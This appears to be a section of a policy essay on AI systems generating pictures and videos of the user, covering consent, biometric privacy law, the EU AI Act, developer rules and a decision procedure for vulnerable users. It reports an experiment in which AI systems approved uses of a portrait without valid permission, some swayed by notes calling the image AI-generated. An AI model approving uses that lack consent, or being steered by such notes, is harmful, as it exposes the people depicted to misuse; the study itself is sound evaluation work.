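Reuse raises a different problem. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that people can't meaningfully consent to outputs they can't foresee. For example, a voice actor might agree to narrate audiobooks and then hear a clone of her voice used to endorse a politician. This is less of a worry for a user who requests every scene herself, but it applies in full to depictions she didn't request.

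Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, propose that people set conditions in advance and that software check each request against them before generating anything. They wrote about creative works and used music as their test case, but the idea suits faces well. A user could forbid the system to make her look thinner than she is, or to show her in an advertisement.

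### Do models respect a recorded permission?

Such conditions are useful only if models follow them. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) tested this with 1,014 runs on five AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A fictional company asked to use Ren's portrait in a conference programme or a skincare advertisement. Each request came with a record of what Ren had agreed to.

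When the prompt included a rule that any use needed valid permission, the systems allowed all 60 authorised requests in the main set of English runs and none of the 300 others, including those where Ren had agreed to something else or had since withdrawn consent. Without the rule, they wrote the advertising material in 12 of 75 runs where they shouldn't have, though never when the record showed a refusal or a withdrawal.

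The exception matters for self-depictions. Ren also used an AI-generated portrait that was clearly recognisable as Ren. With no permission on file, a note that AI had made the image led the systems to allow its use in 5 of 15 runs, and in 8 of 15 when the note also named the company as the file's copyright holder. The same kinds of note about an ordinary photograph never had this effect. In every mistaken approval, the system's stated reason was that an AI-generated image didn't show a real person.

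If someone takes a clip of another person's avatar and gives it to a different system, the clip's provenance mark could lead the system to conclude that it needs nobody's permission. Ren's experiment used one person's face and one AI-generated portrait, so it shows that the mistake happens but not how often. It also didn't test the problem this section began with, because the requester never claimed to be the person in the picture.

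### Withdrawing and deleting

A user who changes her mind can delete her recordings. Google says it then removes her selfie and voice data from its systems, and she can't make new videos with that avatar. Videos she has already published stay up until she deletes them where she posted them. YouTube stores its avatars separately, so she might easily delete one set of recordings without realizing that the other remains.

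Automatic expiry may not remove data that a user has forgotten about. Google deletes avatar recordings after three years without use, but YouTube can keep a likeness detection template for up to three years after the person last signed in to YouTube. Someone who enrolled and forgot about it, but still signs in regularly, could have a template on file indefinitely.

A user can delete a bad picture, but training on her data is harder to undo. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that once a model has learned from someone's data, removing the influence is difficult and may be impossible at scale. That is a good reason to ask about training separately and to assume the answer is no.

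### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry but excludes photographs. The law therefore doesn't cover a selfie, but it may cover a face template computed from one. Biometric Update's *Settlements mount in Illinois face biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that a federal judge took the view that face data from photos may be covered, in a case against Onfido, an identity-checking company.

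Before collecting such data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be signed electronically. The company must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data. People can sue for at least $1,000 if the company was negligent and at least $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. Since 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same data from someone by the same method owes that person only one payment.

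Several people have sued over pictures they asked for. The Illinois radio station Cities 92.9 reports that John Adams uploaded a photo of his face to Gemini and asked for a professional portrait in a suit. He consented to the picture, but he alleges that Google scanned his face without written consent and didn't properly explain what would happen to the scan. MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026) describes a similar accusation against SpaceXAI by a man who wanted a headshot, and the Russian trade site Sostav.ru reported in November 2026 that Claude's developer, Anthropic, faced one too. These are allegations, and the companies could argue that editing a photo doesn't involve scanning face geometry.

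Cities 92.9 notes that no lawsuit under the act has established real harm and that lawyers have benefited most. That is a fair objection to the size of the payments. The legislature also had a fair reason to act before harm occurs, because a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a face.

Encryption may not spare a company these duties. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 30 September ruling that encrypted face data in the cloud still counts as Apple's. Therapists may have more freedom, because the act exempts information captured from patients in a health care setting. The scope of that exemption is unsettled. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*, an appeals court wants more evidence on whether it protects a company that let people try on glasses online.

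The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all personal data, and consent is one of several legal grounds for using it. Pistilli and Trevelin explain that when a company relies on consent, the person must give it freely through a clear action, separately for each purpose, and must be able to withdraw it at any time. A single "I agree" for both making videos and training models would be hard to defend under that rule.

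The GDPR prohibits companies from using biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless the person has given explicit consent or another listed exception applies. A template that checks whether the user is who she says she is falls under this rule, while one that only helps to draw her face arguably doesn't, so the company that does more to verify identity takes on the heavier legal duty. Illinois's definition of a face scan doesn't mention the scan's purpose. Google says it doesn't use avatar recordings to identify anyone, but acknowledges that some of the data may count as biometric in some places.

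### Other people in the frame

Google tells people recording an avatar to keep other faces, including those in pictures, out of the background. But an uploaded photo may show several people. A woman who uploads a wedding photo and asks to appear in a ballgown can consent for herself but not for the bridesmaids.

The Illinois act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, so people who have never used a service can have rights against it. Fortune (2015) reported that Brian Norberg, who said he had never used the photo site Shutterfly, sued the company for allegedly adding his face to its database after somebody else uploaded and tagged his picture.

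Software can usually avoid this problem. It can detect that a photo contains several faces without identifying them, ask the user which one is hers, and crop out the rest before computing a template. If the new scene needs a crowd, the model can generate one with fictional faces. A friend who is supposed to be recognisable should agree to that particular scene.

### Users who may not be able to consent

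Pistilli and Trevelin take three requirements for valid consent from medical ethics: the person must have the capacity to decide, understand what they are agreeing to, and choose freely. Identity checks test none of these. Caitlin Ner, who became manic and then psychotic while generating pictures of herself, could presumably have passed an identity check throughout by turning her head and reading out numbers.

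The capacity to consent also depends on the decision. A man with early dementia may understand that he will see a picture of himself at the seaside, but not what it means for a company to train a model on his face. Refusing him the picture because he can't agree to the training would be unkind, and is necessary only if the company insists on asking for both at once.

Google tells adults not to let minors record an avatar, but a liveness check doesn't verify that someone is at least 18. Under the Illinois act, a "legally authorized representative" can sign for someone else, which for a child would normally mean a parent. The GDPR lets children consent to an online service's use of their data from age 16, or as young as 13 in countries that have lowered the limit. Processing a child's face can be lawful under these rules even if the resulting picture isn't good for the child.

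Consent given at school or work may not be free, even when everyone understands the terms. *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), by Loevy, a law firm suing Google, says the company paid $8.75 million in 2025 to settle claims that it built face and voice models of Illinois schoolchildren without notice or consent. A pupil can't easily refuse software that the class uses, and an employee can't easily refuse a manager who wants everyone to have an avatar for training videos. The Illinois act accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment, but an employer would struggle to rely on one under the GDPR, which requires consent to be freely given.

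## What do developers' rules and the law now say?

Most published rules on synthetic pictures of real people depend on whether the person shown has agreed, so they permit a great deal when that person is making the request. A few rules apply no matter who asks, most importantly the bans on sexual images of minors. Hardly any deal directly with the pictures that have the best evidence of harm, such as those showing a thinner version of the user.

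### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list what people may not do with the company's products. None of these rules is specifically about pictures of the user, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Subject | OpenAI's rule | If the user is the person shown |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | No using someone's image or voice without consent in ways that could pass for real | The user consents by asking |
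| Sexual content | No non-consensual intimate content | The rule doesn't forbid it for adults |
| Self-harm and eating disorders | No promoting or facilitating either | Applies in full |
| Under-18s | No sexualising them, promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise to them, or shaming their bodies | Applies in full |
| Deception | No fraud, deceit or impersonation | Applies if the picture is meant to fool somebody else |

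Someone who makes a video of herself at a desk to convince her employer that she was at work breaks the last rule, even though she consented to the depiction.

OpenAI's *Service terms* add a condition for voices. Customers who use its Prompt-to-Voice tool need a person's express consent to reproduce that person's voice, and must also make clear that the speech is AI-generated. A customer who clones his own voice automatically meets the consent requirement but must still make the disclosure.

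An adult who requests a nude picture of herself would probably be refused, although the rule on sexual content does not seem to forbid the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists sexual imagery of real people among the deepfakes that violate its policies, and mentions no exception for people who consent. Software checks the typed request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. For sexual prompts to one of its two new models, the checks blocked the result 89.1% of the time, the model produced an acceptable picture 10.4% of the time, and a forbidden picture got through 0.52% of the time.

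For self-harm prompts, a forbidden picture got through 1.13% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report separate figures for eating disorders, so the test doesn't show whether the checks would stop an underweight woman, whose request might look like anyone else's, from getting a thinner picture of herself.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, OpenAI used to refuse some requests to change people's bodies, such as "make the person heavier", but stopped in 2025 because refusing implied that being heavy was offensive. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour there, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* of finding ways to "responsibly increase user freedom". Avoiding insult is a good reason to allow a heavier picture, but it doesn't apply when someone who is already too thin asks to be shown thinner.

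The Sora app, which has since closed, came closer to having a rule about altered bodies. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes an optional setting that limited major changes to a user's appearance and kept their likeness out of embarrassing situations. The setting was probably meant for people who let others use their likeness, but a similar one could let users restrict their own future requests.

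### Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Google restricts its avatars to adults and watermarks the videos. Its rules on sexual content are also stricter than OpenAI's written policy. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans material created for pornography or sexual gratification, even if the person shown consents. It also bans facilitating self-harm and impersonating someone without disclosure in order to deceive.

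The protections that Meta cited in defence of Muse Image presumably limit self-depictions too, since a user is also a real person.

xAI, the developer of Grok that now operates as SpaceXAI, banned pornographic depictions of real people in its 2025 acceptable use policy. That didn't prevent a wave of requests around the start of 2026 to undress women in photos on X, the social network where Grok answers users. In January, X said it would stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. It announced no exception for people editing their own photos, so a woman who wanted to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it was out of luck. The restriction is crude, but it works without anyone having to establish whose body is in the picture.

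Anthropic, which makes Claude, comes closest to a rule on body image. Its usage policy of September 2025 prohibits promoting disordered eating and unhealthy or unattainable beauty standards, regardless of whose body it is. It is unclear whether making one slimmer picture for one adult counts as promoting a standard.

### When no specific rule applies

No rule above clearly settles what a model should do if a man asks to see himself ten kilos lighter. The model then has to rely on more general guidance about users' freedom and welfare, which OpenAI and Anthropic include in their published descriptions of how they want their models to behave.

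OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, written about an earlier version, explains that no idea is off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing "significant harm to the user or others". Harm to the user counts, so on this principle his consent to the picture wouldn't be enough by itself. But the principle is about discussing ideas and extends to pictures only by analogy.

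According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the 2025 version says that models should not encourage self-harm, and that they should generally comply when a user supplies sensitive material and asks them to transform it, unless it is sexual content involving a minor. If the rule about transforming material applies to photographs as well as text, it favours letting people edit their own pictures. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026, adding guidance on how models should relate to teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

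In January 2026, Anthropic published its current form of guidance for Claude, a long document it calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to care about their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wants. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally to lean towards autonomy. It also wants people to rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection.

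A request from a healthy, curious man to see himself ten kilos lighter is an easy case under either document. The constitution's test of reflection is more useful for repeated requests, because someone who generates a slimmer image of himself every night might well say, if asked on a good day, that he wished he didn't.

### Marks and labels under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires openness about synthetic content. It has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the EU postponed other parts of the Act, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, and that deadline has passed. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation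 FEDIL.

Two duties matter most for self-depictions. A provider, the company that offers the AI system, must put a machine-readable mark in the output and make the output detectable as AI-generated. A deployer, a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, must tell viewers when they are looking at a deepfake. Someone who uses the system only for private purposes does not have to label anything.

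The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give many examples of what needs a mark or a label. Applied to pictures of the user, they suggest the following.

| What the system makes | Machine-readable mark | Visible label, private use | Visible label, professional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's photo with red-eye removed | No | No | No |
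| The user's photo with a different body shape | Yes | No | Yes, if it could mislead viewers |
| A realistic video of a speech the user never gave | Yes | No | Yes |
| The user facing a dragon | Yes | No | No |

The dragon needs no visible label because the Commission excludes scenes that are physically impossible and have no potential to mislead. Another of its examples is people flying without mechanical aids, which would cover YouTube's suggestion of the user above the clouds. The provider's duty to mark the file has no such exclusion.

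Private use includes posting a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity, unless the person regularly earns money from the activity. An amateur runner can therefore post an unlabelled synthetic picture of herself crossing a finishing line, but a paid fitness influencer would have to label it.

The employee who sends colleagues a synthetic video update because she isn't camera-ready is acting in a professional capacity. The European Commission treats a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff as a deepfake, and an ordinary employee's avatar is no different in principle. The duty to label it would fall on her employer. Viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools, so an invisible watermark isn't enough. Her consent doesn't remove the duty, because the label is for her colleagues.

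Realistic speech in a particular person's voice normally needs a mark, but the European Commission exempts assistive technology that only turns a disabled person's own input into speech, including in a customised synthetic voice. For example, a man who lost his speech in a stroke could type his own words and have a clone of his old voice read them without a mark. The exemption probably wouldn't apply if a language model wrote the words for him.

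Article 50 also requires providers to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious, and the notice must suit children if they are likely to use the system. A user who uploads a selfie to talk to a simulation of himself at 70 hardly needs this notice. Virtual doubles in a headset may not need marks if the scene is generated live, nobody records it, marking isn't technically feasible, and the user knows the scene is synthetic.

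The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers can more safely rely on a code of practice on marking and labelling. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate for showing compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

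### Synthetic people in advertisements

Suppose a soft-drink company shows a man an unrequested picture of himself holding its can. Because the company is acting professionally, Article 50 requires it to label the picture if it is a deepfake. The company could argue that the picture isn't a deepfake, because the only person who sees it knows he never held the can. This argument has some force, since the European Commission considers what the foreseeable audience expects. But a picture can be a deepfake even if nobody intended to deceive, and a system that shows such pictures to thousands of people will reach some who can't remember whether they posed for them.

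The advertiser has a weaker case if the picture flatters the product. The European Commission counts an AI-generated product image as a deepfake if it could mislead people about the product, for instance by making it look more appealing. That would include a try-on picture that makes a cheap jacket hang like an expensive one. A label would satisfy Article 50, but the picture could still break consumer law.

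New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026. The law was designed for invented actors and models, and its definition covers only figures who can't be recognised as any real performer. An advertisement showing the viewer's own face therefore seems to fall outside the law, even though it appeals to him more personally than one with an invented performer.

### Sexual images of adults

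Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, as well as sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover cartoons or partial nudity that leaves those parts hidden, so a system may still show someone in a swimsuit.

Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the particular image. An adult who asks for a nude picture of herself can meet this standard with the request itself, but not with the single "I agree" she tapped when she set up her avatar. If the system made a nude picture of her without being asked, she would not have consented to it, and the company couldn't rely on her general permission to use her face.

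The prohibition covers systems intended to make such images, like the "nudification" apps that undress people in ordinary photos. It also covers general image generators that foreseeably and reproducibly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. A company can't exempt a system of the first kind by telling users to upload only photos of themselves. According to the recitals, a system designed for intimate images should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A checkbox saying "this is me" would demonstrate very little, because a former boyfriend uploading photos of his ex could tick it too.

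The European Union allows clothing try-ons and medical simulations if the person explicitly consents to any exposure. For example, a surgeon could show a patient a realistic picture of how her chest would look after a mastectomy. The EU also doesn't prohibit brightening an existing nude photo, since this exposes nothing more.

The ban on using such systems applies only to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people acting purely privately, so the former boyfriend would have to answer to criminal law instead. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of an identifiable adult without consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The American law targets publication, so a woman who makes such a picture of herself and keeps it private doesn't break it. If someone else posts the picture,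 she can use the law against them even though she consented to making it. British law goes further and makes it an offence to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, even if nobody publishes it, but an adult who depicts herself commits no offence.

### Sexual images of minors

This leeway doesn't apply to anyone under 18. The European Union now prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The same limits on when a provider is responsible apply, but there is no exception for consent, so neither a 16-year-old nor her parents can authorise a sexual picture of her. The only exception is for work that national law permits, such as police investigations or tests of whether a system's safeguards work.

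OpenAI's policy has the same effect. It bans sexualising anyone under 18, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says that its staff report all child sexual abuse material, including uploads and requests, to the American clearing house NCMEC and immediately ban the accounts. OpenAI describes no exception for young people depicting themselves. A girl who uploads a nude selfie to have her skin smoothed could lose her account and be reported, when she may be the one who needs protection. It is clearly right to refuse to edit the picture, but wrong to treat her like an adult offender.

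Companies also have to decide what to do when they can't tell someone's age. Sora applied stricter limits to uploaded pictures of children and of what OpenAI called "young-looking persons". Some 20-year-olds who looked 15 must have had legal requests refused. For sexual images, that is a small harm worth accepting, because mistaking a child for an adult produces an image that no one was entitled to make.

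## How should a model answer a request to depict the user?

When an adult asks for a realistic picture of themselves, a model should usually make it. The main exceptions are pictures meant to deceive somebody else and pictures that would worsen an illness the user shows signs of. Developers' rules and the law leave most borderline cases to the model's judgment, and the evidence on harm covers only some of them. The right response in these cases therefore depends largely on how a model should balance respecting people's choices about themselves with protecting them.

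### Leaving it to the user

Many people would say that users shouldn't have to explain why they want an AI system to depict them, just as they don't have to explain why they use a mirror or a photo editor. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) offers some philosophical support for this view. It argues that a deepfake can seriously wrong someone, even if it does no harm, because it overrides their authority over their own image. If people have that authority, they can also use it to permit a depiction. Pistilli and Trevelin likewise treat control over one's self-representation as part of autonomy.

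A user's consent to being depicted removes the usual objection to deepfakes, but it doesn't entitle the user to the model's help. Similarly, a surgeon may decline to perform an operation even though the patient's consent makes it permissible. The model still has to consider whether making the requested depiction is a good idea.

The comparison with a mirror is also weaker than it seems. Unlike a mirror, a model invents details, and it may slim a user's waist without being asked. More importantly, a model may have information about the user that a mirror can't, for example if she said an hour ago that she had eaten nothing since Tuesday.

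There is also a practical argument for permissiveness, since someone whom one model refuses can try another. Madary and Metzinger (2016) raise a similar problem in *Real Virtuality*, a code of conduct for virtual reality. They doubt that anyone could control who uses which avatar, because technical measures against digital piracy have mostly failed. This is a good reason to allow harmless pictures without fuss, but a poor reason to help with insurance fraud, and even a short delay and a kind word may help someone who is ill.

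You can also let a version of yourself influence you without losing autonomy. *Social Media Clones* (2025) explored how people would feel about AI clones that act for them online. Participants were wary of being influenced by their own clones, but found it easier to justify when the clone matched how they already saw themselves. One thought this influence was "more like personal growth". Someone who asks for a video of herself speaking calmly is asking for this kind of influence.

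### Leaving it to clinics

Madary and Metzinger are stricter about treatment. They want researchers to study therapeutic uses of virtual reality only with certified medical personnel present. They also want researchers to screen volunteers for psychological vulnerabilities and warn them that the experience may have lasting effects on their behaviour, some of them unknown. They suspect that heavy use could trigger depersonalisation, in which people's own bodies or actions feel unreal to them, though they say they are speculating.

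Their recommendations concern headsets and research, so applying them to a picture on a phone requires a further argument. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2023) supply one in a paper on AI clones. According to Park and colleagues, it describes "doppelganger-phobia", a negative reaction to a clone that seems to exploit or displace one's identity, and identity fragmentation, in which having several replicas makes it harder to keep a single sense of self. Park and colleagues see a related risk in their own language tutor, which gives learners' voices a standardised English accent and so may affect how they think they should sound. *Talking to an AI Mirror* warns that a clone could reinforce a user's negative self-talk by copying it, and suggests that monitoring by mental health professionals might help.

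These worries are reasonable, but they don't establish how often such things happen. The title of Lee, Ma and colleagues' paper begins with *Speculating on risks*. A clinical restriction would certainly have drawbacks. Therapists are scarce and expensive, and a nervous speaker shouldn't need an appointment to see herself give a good talk. Taken broadly, the restriction would even apply to showing a user how they would look with a different haircut.

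The argument is more convincing when limited to uses that belong in a clinic, such as showing a patient with anorexia her body at different weights or recreating an assault for the person who survived it. Somebody has to watch the patient's reaction and be able to stop. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) proposes a framework for making therapeutic self-clone chatbots safe, and a clinic could run such a system under its own instructions. A general-purpose model can't check a user's claim that her therapist suggested the picture, and it doesn't have to if the therapist has a tool designed for this.

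Madary and Metzinger also warn that patients may expect too much of a treatment because the technology is new. A model should therefore avoid calling a self-depiction a treatment, even when it agrees to make the depiction.

### Saying yes and adjusting

The third option is to comply by default and adjust to the context. Its main advantage is that the model can treat the same picture differently when it is a joke for one user and a danger to another. Its main weakness is that it relies on the model's judgement. Two users may get different answers to identical requests, and the model may use something a user disclosed in distress to decide what she is allowed to see.

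Being open about adjustments answers part of this objection. If a woman asks to look much slimmer and the model makes her only a little slimmer without telling her, she may conclude that this is the best she could hope for. A model that changes a request should tell the user what it changed and why, so that the user can object or go elsewhere.

There is some evidence on how the choice of pictures steers people. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Some spoke for about seven to ten minutes with an aged likeness of themselves that had taken one option. Others met an older self for each option, and some of these also met a third who had taken a path the system invented. A control group thought the decision over as they normally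 would.

| Older selves they met | Change in preference | Same change in control group |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first option | 18% moved to it | 8% |
| Only the second option | 15% moved to it | 5% |
| Both options | 34% switched between them | 11% |
| Both, plus an invented option | 20% chose the invented one | 3% |

The results for a single older self could be chance, although the paper's summary calls them significant. Nobody suggested a third option to the control group, so the last row may partly reflect the effect of mentioning a third option at all. Still, eight of 40 people came to prefer a future that software had proposed minutes earlier, and the researchers had designed every older self to describe its life positively.

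Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing more than one future by default, presenting each as a simulation rather than a prediction, letting users correct what feels wrong, and supporting their thinking rather than advising them. This is sensible when the user wants help with a decision. The experiment only partly supports the first recommendation, because meeting both future selves removed the push toward one option but changed more minds. Participants also valued the older self's account of its achievements more than its realistic looks, so when a picture seems risky, a conversation may give the user most of what they wanted.

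### Why screening is hard

A model can adjust its answers for vulnerable users only if it can identify them. Suppose 10,000 people ask to see themselves slimmer, and 500 of them have an eating disorder. Based on what they write, the model correctly flags 70% of those 500 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. All the figures in this calculation are illustrative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
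| Eating disorder | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| No eating disorder | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,300 | 8,700 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the people the model flags are ill, and it misses 150 people who are. That percentage would be lower for a rarer condition. If 100 of the 10,000 people were ill, the model would flag 1,060, and only 70 of them, about 7%, would have the disorder.

A model that refused everyone it flagged would turn away 950 healthy people to protect 350 ill ones. Refusing would do more good than harm if the picture would harm each ill person more than 2.7 times as much as a refusal harms a healthy one, and worsening an eating disorder is surely much worse than missing out on a picture. But this assumes that the ill people don't get the picture elsewhere. If nine in ten of them get it from another app, the picture would have to do about 27 times as much harm as a refusal to justify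 refusing.

A gentler option is for the model to first ask everyone it flags what the picture is for. Suppose 60% of the ill people and 5% of the healthy ones give an answer that deepens the concern. The model would then decline about 258 requests, 210 of them (roughly four in five) from people who are ill. This is far more accurate than declining every flagged request, but the model would make the picture for 290 ill people rather than 150, because 140 of those it flagged gave reassuring answers. People with eating disorders often hide them, so even 60% may be optimistic.

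Asking therefore doesn't replace safeguards that apply to everyone. A model can decline to show any user at a dangerously low weight, and avoid praising the thinner version or offering to take off a few more kilos. These safeguards don't depend on the model identifying who is ill, so they also help users whose illness it misses.

Researchers can screen volunteers better than a model can screen users. Madary and Metzinger suggest excluding volunteers who score above a threshold on questionnaires about dissociation or depersonalisation, whereas a model may have only a two-line message to judge from. A model that remembered months of conversation could screen users better, but they might then stop telling it when they are unwell.

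### A decision procedure

The following questions would catch most of the problems. The last column separates what research supports from what is a matter of judgement.

| Question | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the idea? | If the user did, continue. If the system did, ask in words before making anything | Evidence that such pictures influence people; judgement that they should choose the influence |
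| Whose face is it? | If this is unclear, ask for verification. If it belongs to someone who hasn't agreed, decline | Judgement, backed by law |
| What does it show? | Comply with attainable skills and obvious fantasy. Leave the body alone unless asked, and decline dangerous targets | Short-term experiments on slimming; judgement about where to set the limit |
| Who will see it? | If only the user will, continue. If others will, add a visible mark. If they would rely on it as a record, decline | Judgement |
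| Are there signs of vulnerability? | If they are ambiguous, ask. If they are clear, offer another form or decline | Mostly clinical reasoning |
| How often has the user asked? | After many similar requests, ask whether the pictures are helping, and suggest a break if they aren't | Weak evidence; mainly judgement |

In an ordinary case, the model can answer all six questions from the request itself, without the user noticing the procedure. If the answers point to different responses, the model should normally choose the most cautious one, because a picture that is fine for the user can still defraud somebody else.

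In Ren's experiment on recorded permissions, when permission was missing or someone merely claimed to have it, ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 runs, while Gemini, Qwen and Kimi mostly refused outright. Both responses prevent misuse, but a refusal gives an honest user no way to proceed.

The procedure has no option to comply and attach a warning. When no rule was stated, ChatGPT wrote the advertising material in nine of the 15 runs where permission was invalid, and added a caveat each time. As Ren points out, a caveat on a finished advertisement doesn't stop anyone from using it, and a health warning under a picture of an emaciated user would be no more effective.

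### Rehearsing a speech

Suppose a woman has to give a talk next week and asks a model for a video of herself giving it calmly. The model should make the video, because the face is hers, nobody else will see it, and it shows something she can practise.

The model can still make the video more useful. If she has filmed a rehearsal, it could cut out the stumbles and give her footage of things she really did, which is the approach with the best evidence. Otherwise, it should leave her looks alone and make the performance only slightly better than hers. Small experiments support keeping the improvement slight, but they support a rise in confidence more clearly than a better speech, so the model shouldn't promise her a better speech.

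Repetition matters less here than with pictures of the body, but the video may lose its appeal, as the fitness videos did. One participant in He and colleagues' study said that "getting closer to the video gave me a real sense of achievement". So the model could offer a new version after the user has practised, instead of ten on the first evening.

### A body 20 kilos lighter

Suppose two users each ask to see themselves 20 kilos lighter. A man who is 1.80 metres tall and weighs 110 kilos would still be somewhat overweight at 90. A woman who is 1.65 metres tall and weighs 55 kilos would be in danger of dying at 35. The model can treat these requests differently without diagnosing anyone, because it can judge the target weight rather than the person.

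If a man asks for a picture of himself at a lower weight and shows no signs of an eating disorder, the model should make the picture. It should keep his face, skin and muscles as they are, and tell him it is guessing where he would lose the weight. It could also mention that some people feel worse about their bodies after seeing a slimmer version of themselves. If he wants motivation, a video of him climbing a hill at his present size might motivate him just as well, though no trial has compared the two.

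People can have an eating disorder at any weight, so a safe target isn't enough reason to make the picture. Suppose the man adds that he makes himself sick after meals and has asked for a thinner picture every night this week. The model should decline, and it shouldn't offer to show him only ten kilos lighter, because that would give him a target too. It can say that it is worried the picture would hurt him, ask how he is doing, and suggest a doctor or an eating disorder helpline. It would be wise not to offer an accurate picture of him instead, since someone preoccupied with his body may search it for faults.

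The slimming experiments justify some caution with both users. The decision to decline rests on clinical reasoning.

### A preview of gender transition

If an adult who was raised as a boy asks to see herself as a woman, the model should comply and shouldn't treat the request as a sign of illness. She may be deciding what to do, or she may simply want to see herself as she feels she is.

The picture may be unrealistically flattering, because image models tend to idealise. If this one gives her a smaller frame and a fashion model's jaw, she may compare every later photograph with something no treatment could have achieved. The model should keep her age, height and build, offer several plausible looks, and explain that the pictures aren't a medical forecast. A surgeon can give her a better idea of what a particular operation would do.

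This case also shows that a balanced presentation isn't always appropriate. Several possible futures might be useful if she asked for help deciding, but if she asked for one picture, adding a portrait of her as an old man would be insulting.

For a 15-year-old, a model could reasonably show different hair and clothes but avoid predicting the results of hormones or surgery. This is a judgement, since experiments with slimming filters are a poor guide to a picture that may relieve someone's discomfort with her body rather than cause it.

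### A wedding the user missed

A man was in hospital when his sister got married. He uploads a group photo from the wedding and asks the model to put him in it.

Some people would object that such a picture is inauthentic, but Madary and Metzinger are wary of relying on this intuition. They discuss the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could give people any experience they liked. Nozick expected many of us to refuse to plug in, because we care about more than experience. But when Felipe de Brigard told students to imagine that they were already plugged in, many said they would stay. Perhaps people prefer whatever they are used to. In any case, the man knows he wasn't at the wedding, and a picture can express the wish that he had been.

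Unlike the people who edited their own photos for Wu and colleagues, he didn't experience the event, so the picture would fill a gap rather than improve a memory. The scene is also plausible enough for him to mistake it for a real one years later. Requarth points out that couples and friends rely on being able to say "remember when?" and have the other person nod. If he says that to his sister about this event, she will remember that he wasn't there.

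The model should make the edit, but put a visible note on the picture, such as "added later", and save it separately from the original. The note should be part of the image because, as Wu and colleagues warn, the history of an edit may not stay with the photo. The model could also suggest that he ask his sister, since it is her wedding, or offer to make a picture of the two of them celebrating afterwards. Research on doctored images supports the worry about memory, but we can only guess whether a note would protect him years later.

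### The user as a prophet

Two people ask a model to depict them as a prophet addressing a crowd. One needs a poster for a play, and the model should make it. The other writes that he hasn't slept for three nights, has given away his savings, and needs the world to see his true face.

The model should decline the second request. The man's sleeplessness and sudden, costly decisions are warning signs. Religious conviction isn't an illness, and the request alone wouldn't prove that he is ill. The model shouldn't argue with his beliefs or confirm them. It can ask whether anyone is with him, encourage him to contact a doctor or somebody he trusts today, and direct him to emergency services if he may be in danger.

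Offering another form, such as a sermon in his voice or a poem about his mission, would feed the same belief. If the signs were weaker, such as a single remark about a late night, the model should ask how he has been sleeping before it decides.

Madary and Metzinger cite a similar precaution in research, a trial of virtual reality for post-traumatic stress disorder that excluded people with a history of psychosis, bipolar disorder or suicide risk. Caitlin Ner's psychosis makes the danger plausible, but declining is still a judgement. Wrongly refusing a healthy man denies him one picture, which is a much smaller harm than an ill man could suffer from receiving it.

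### A faked injury

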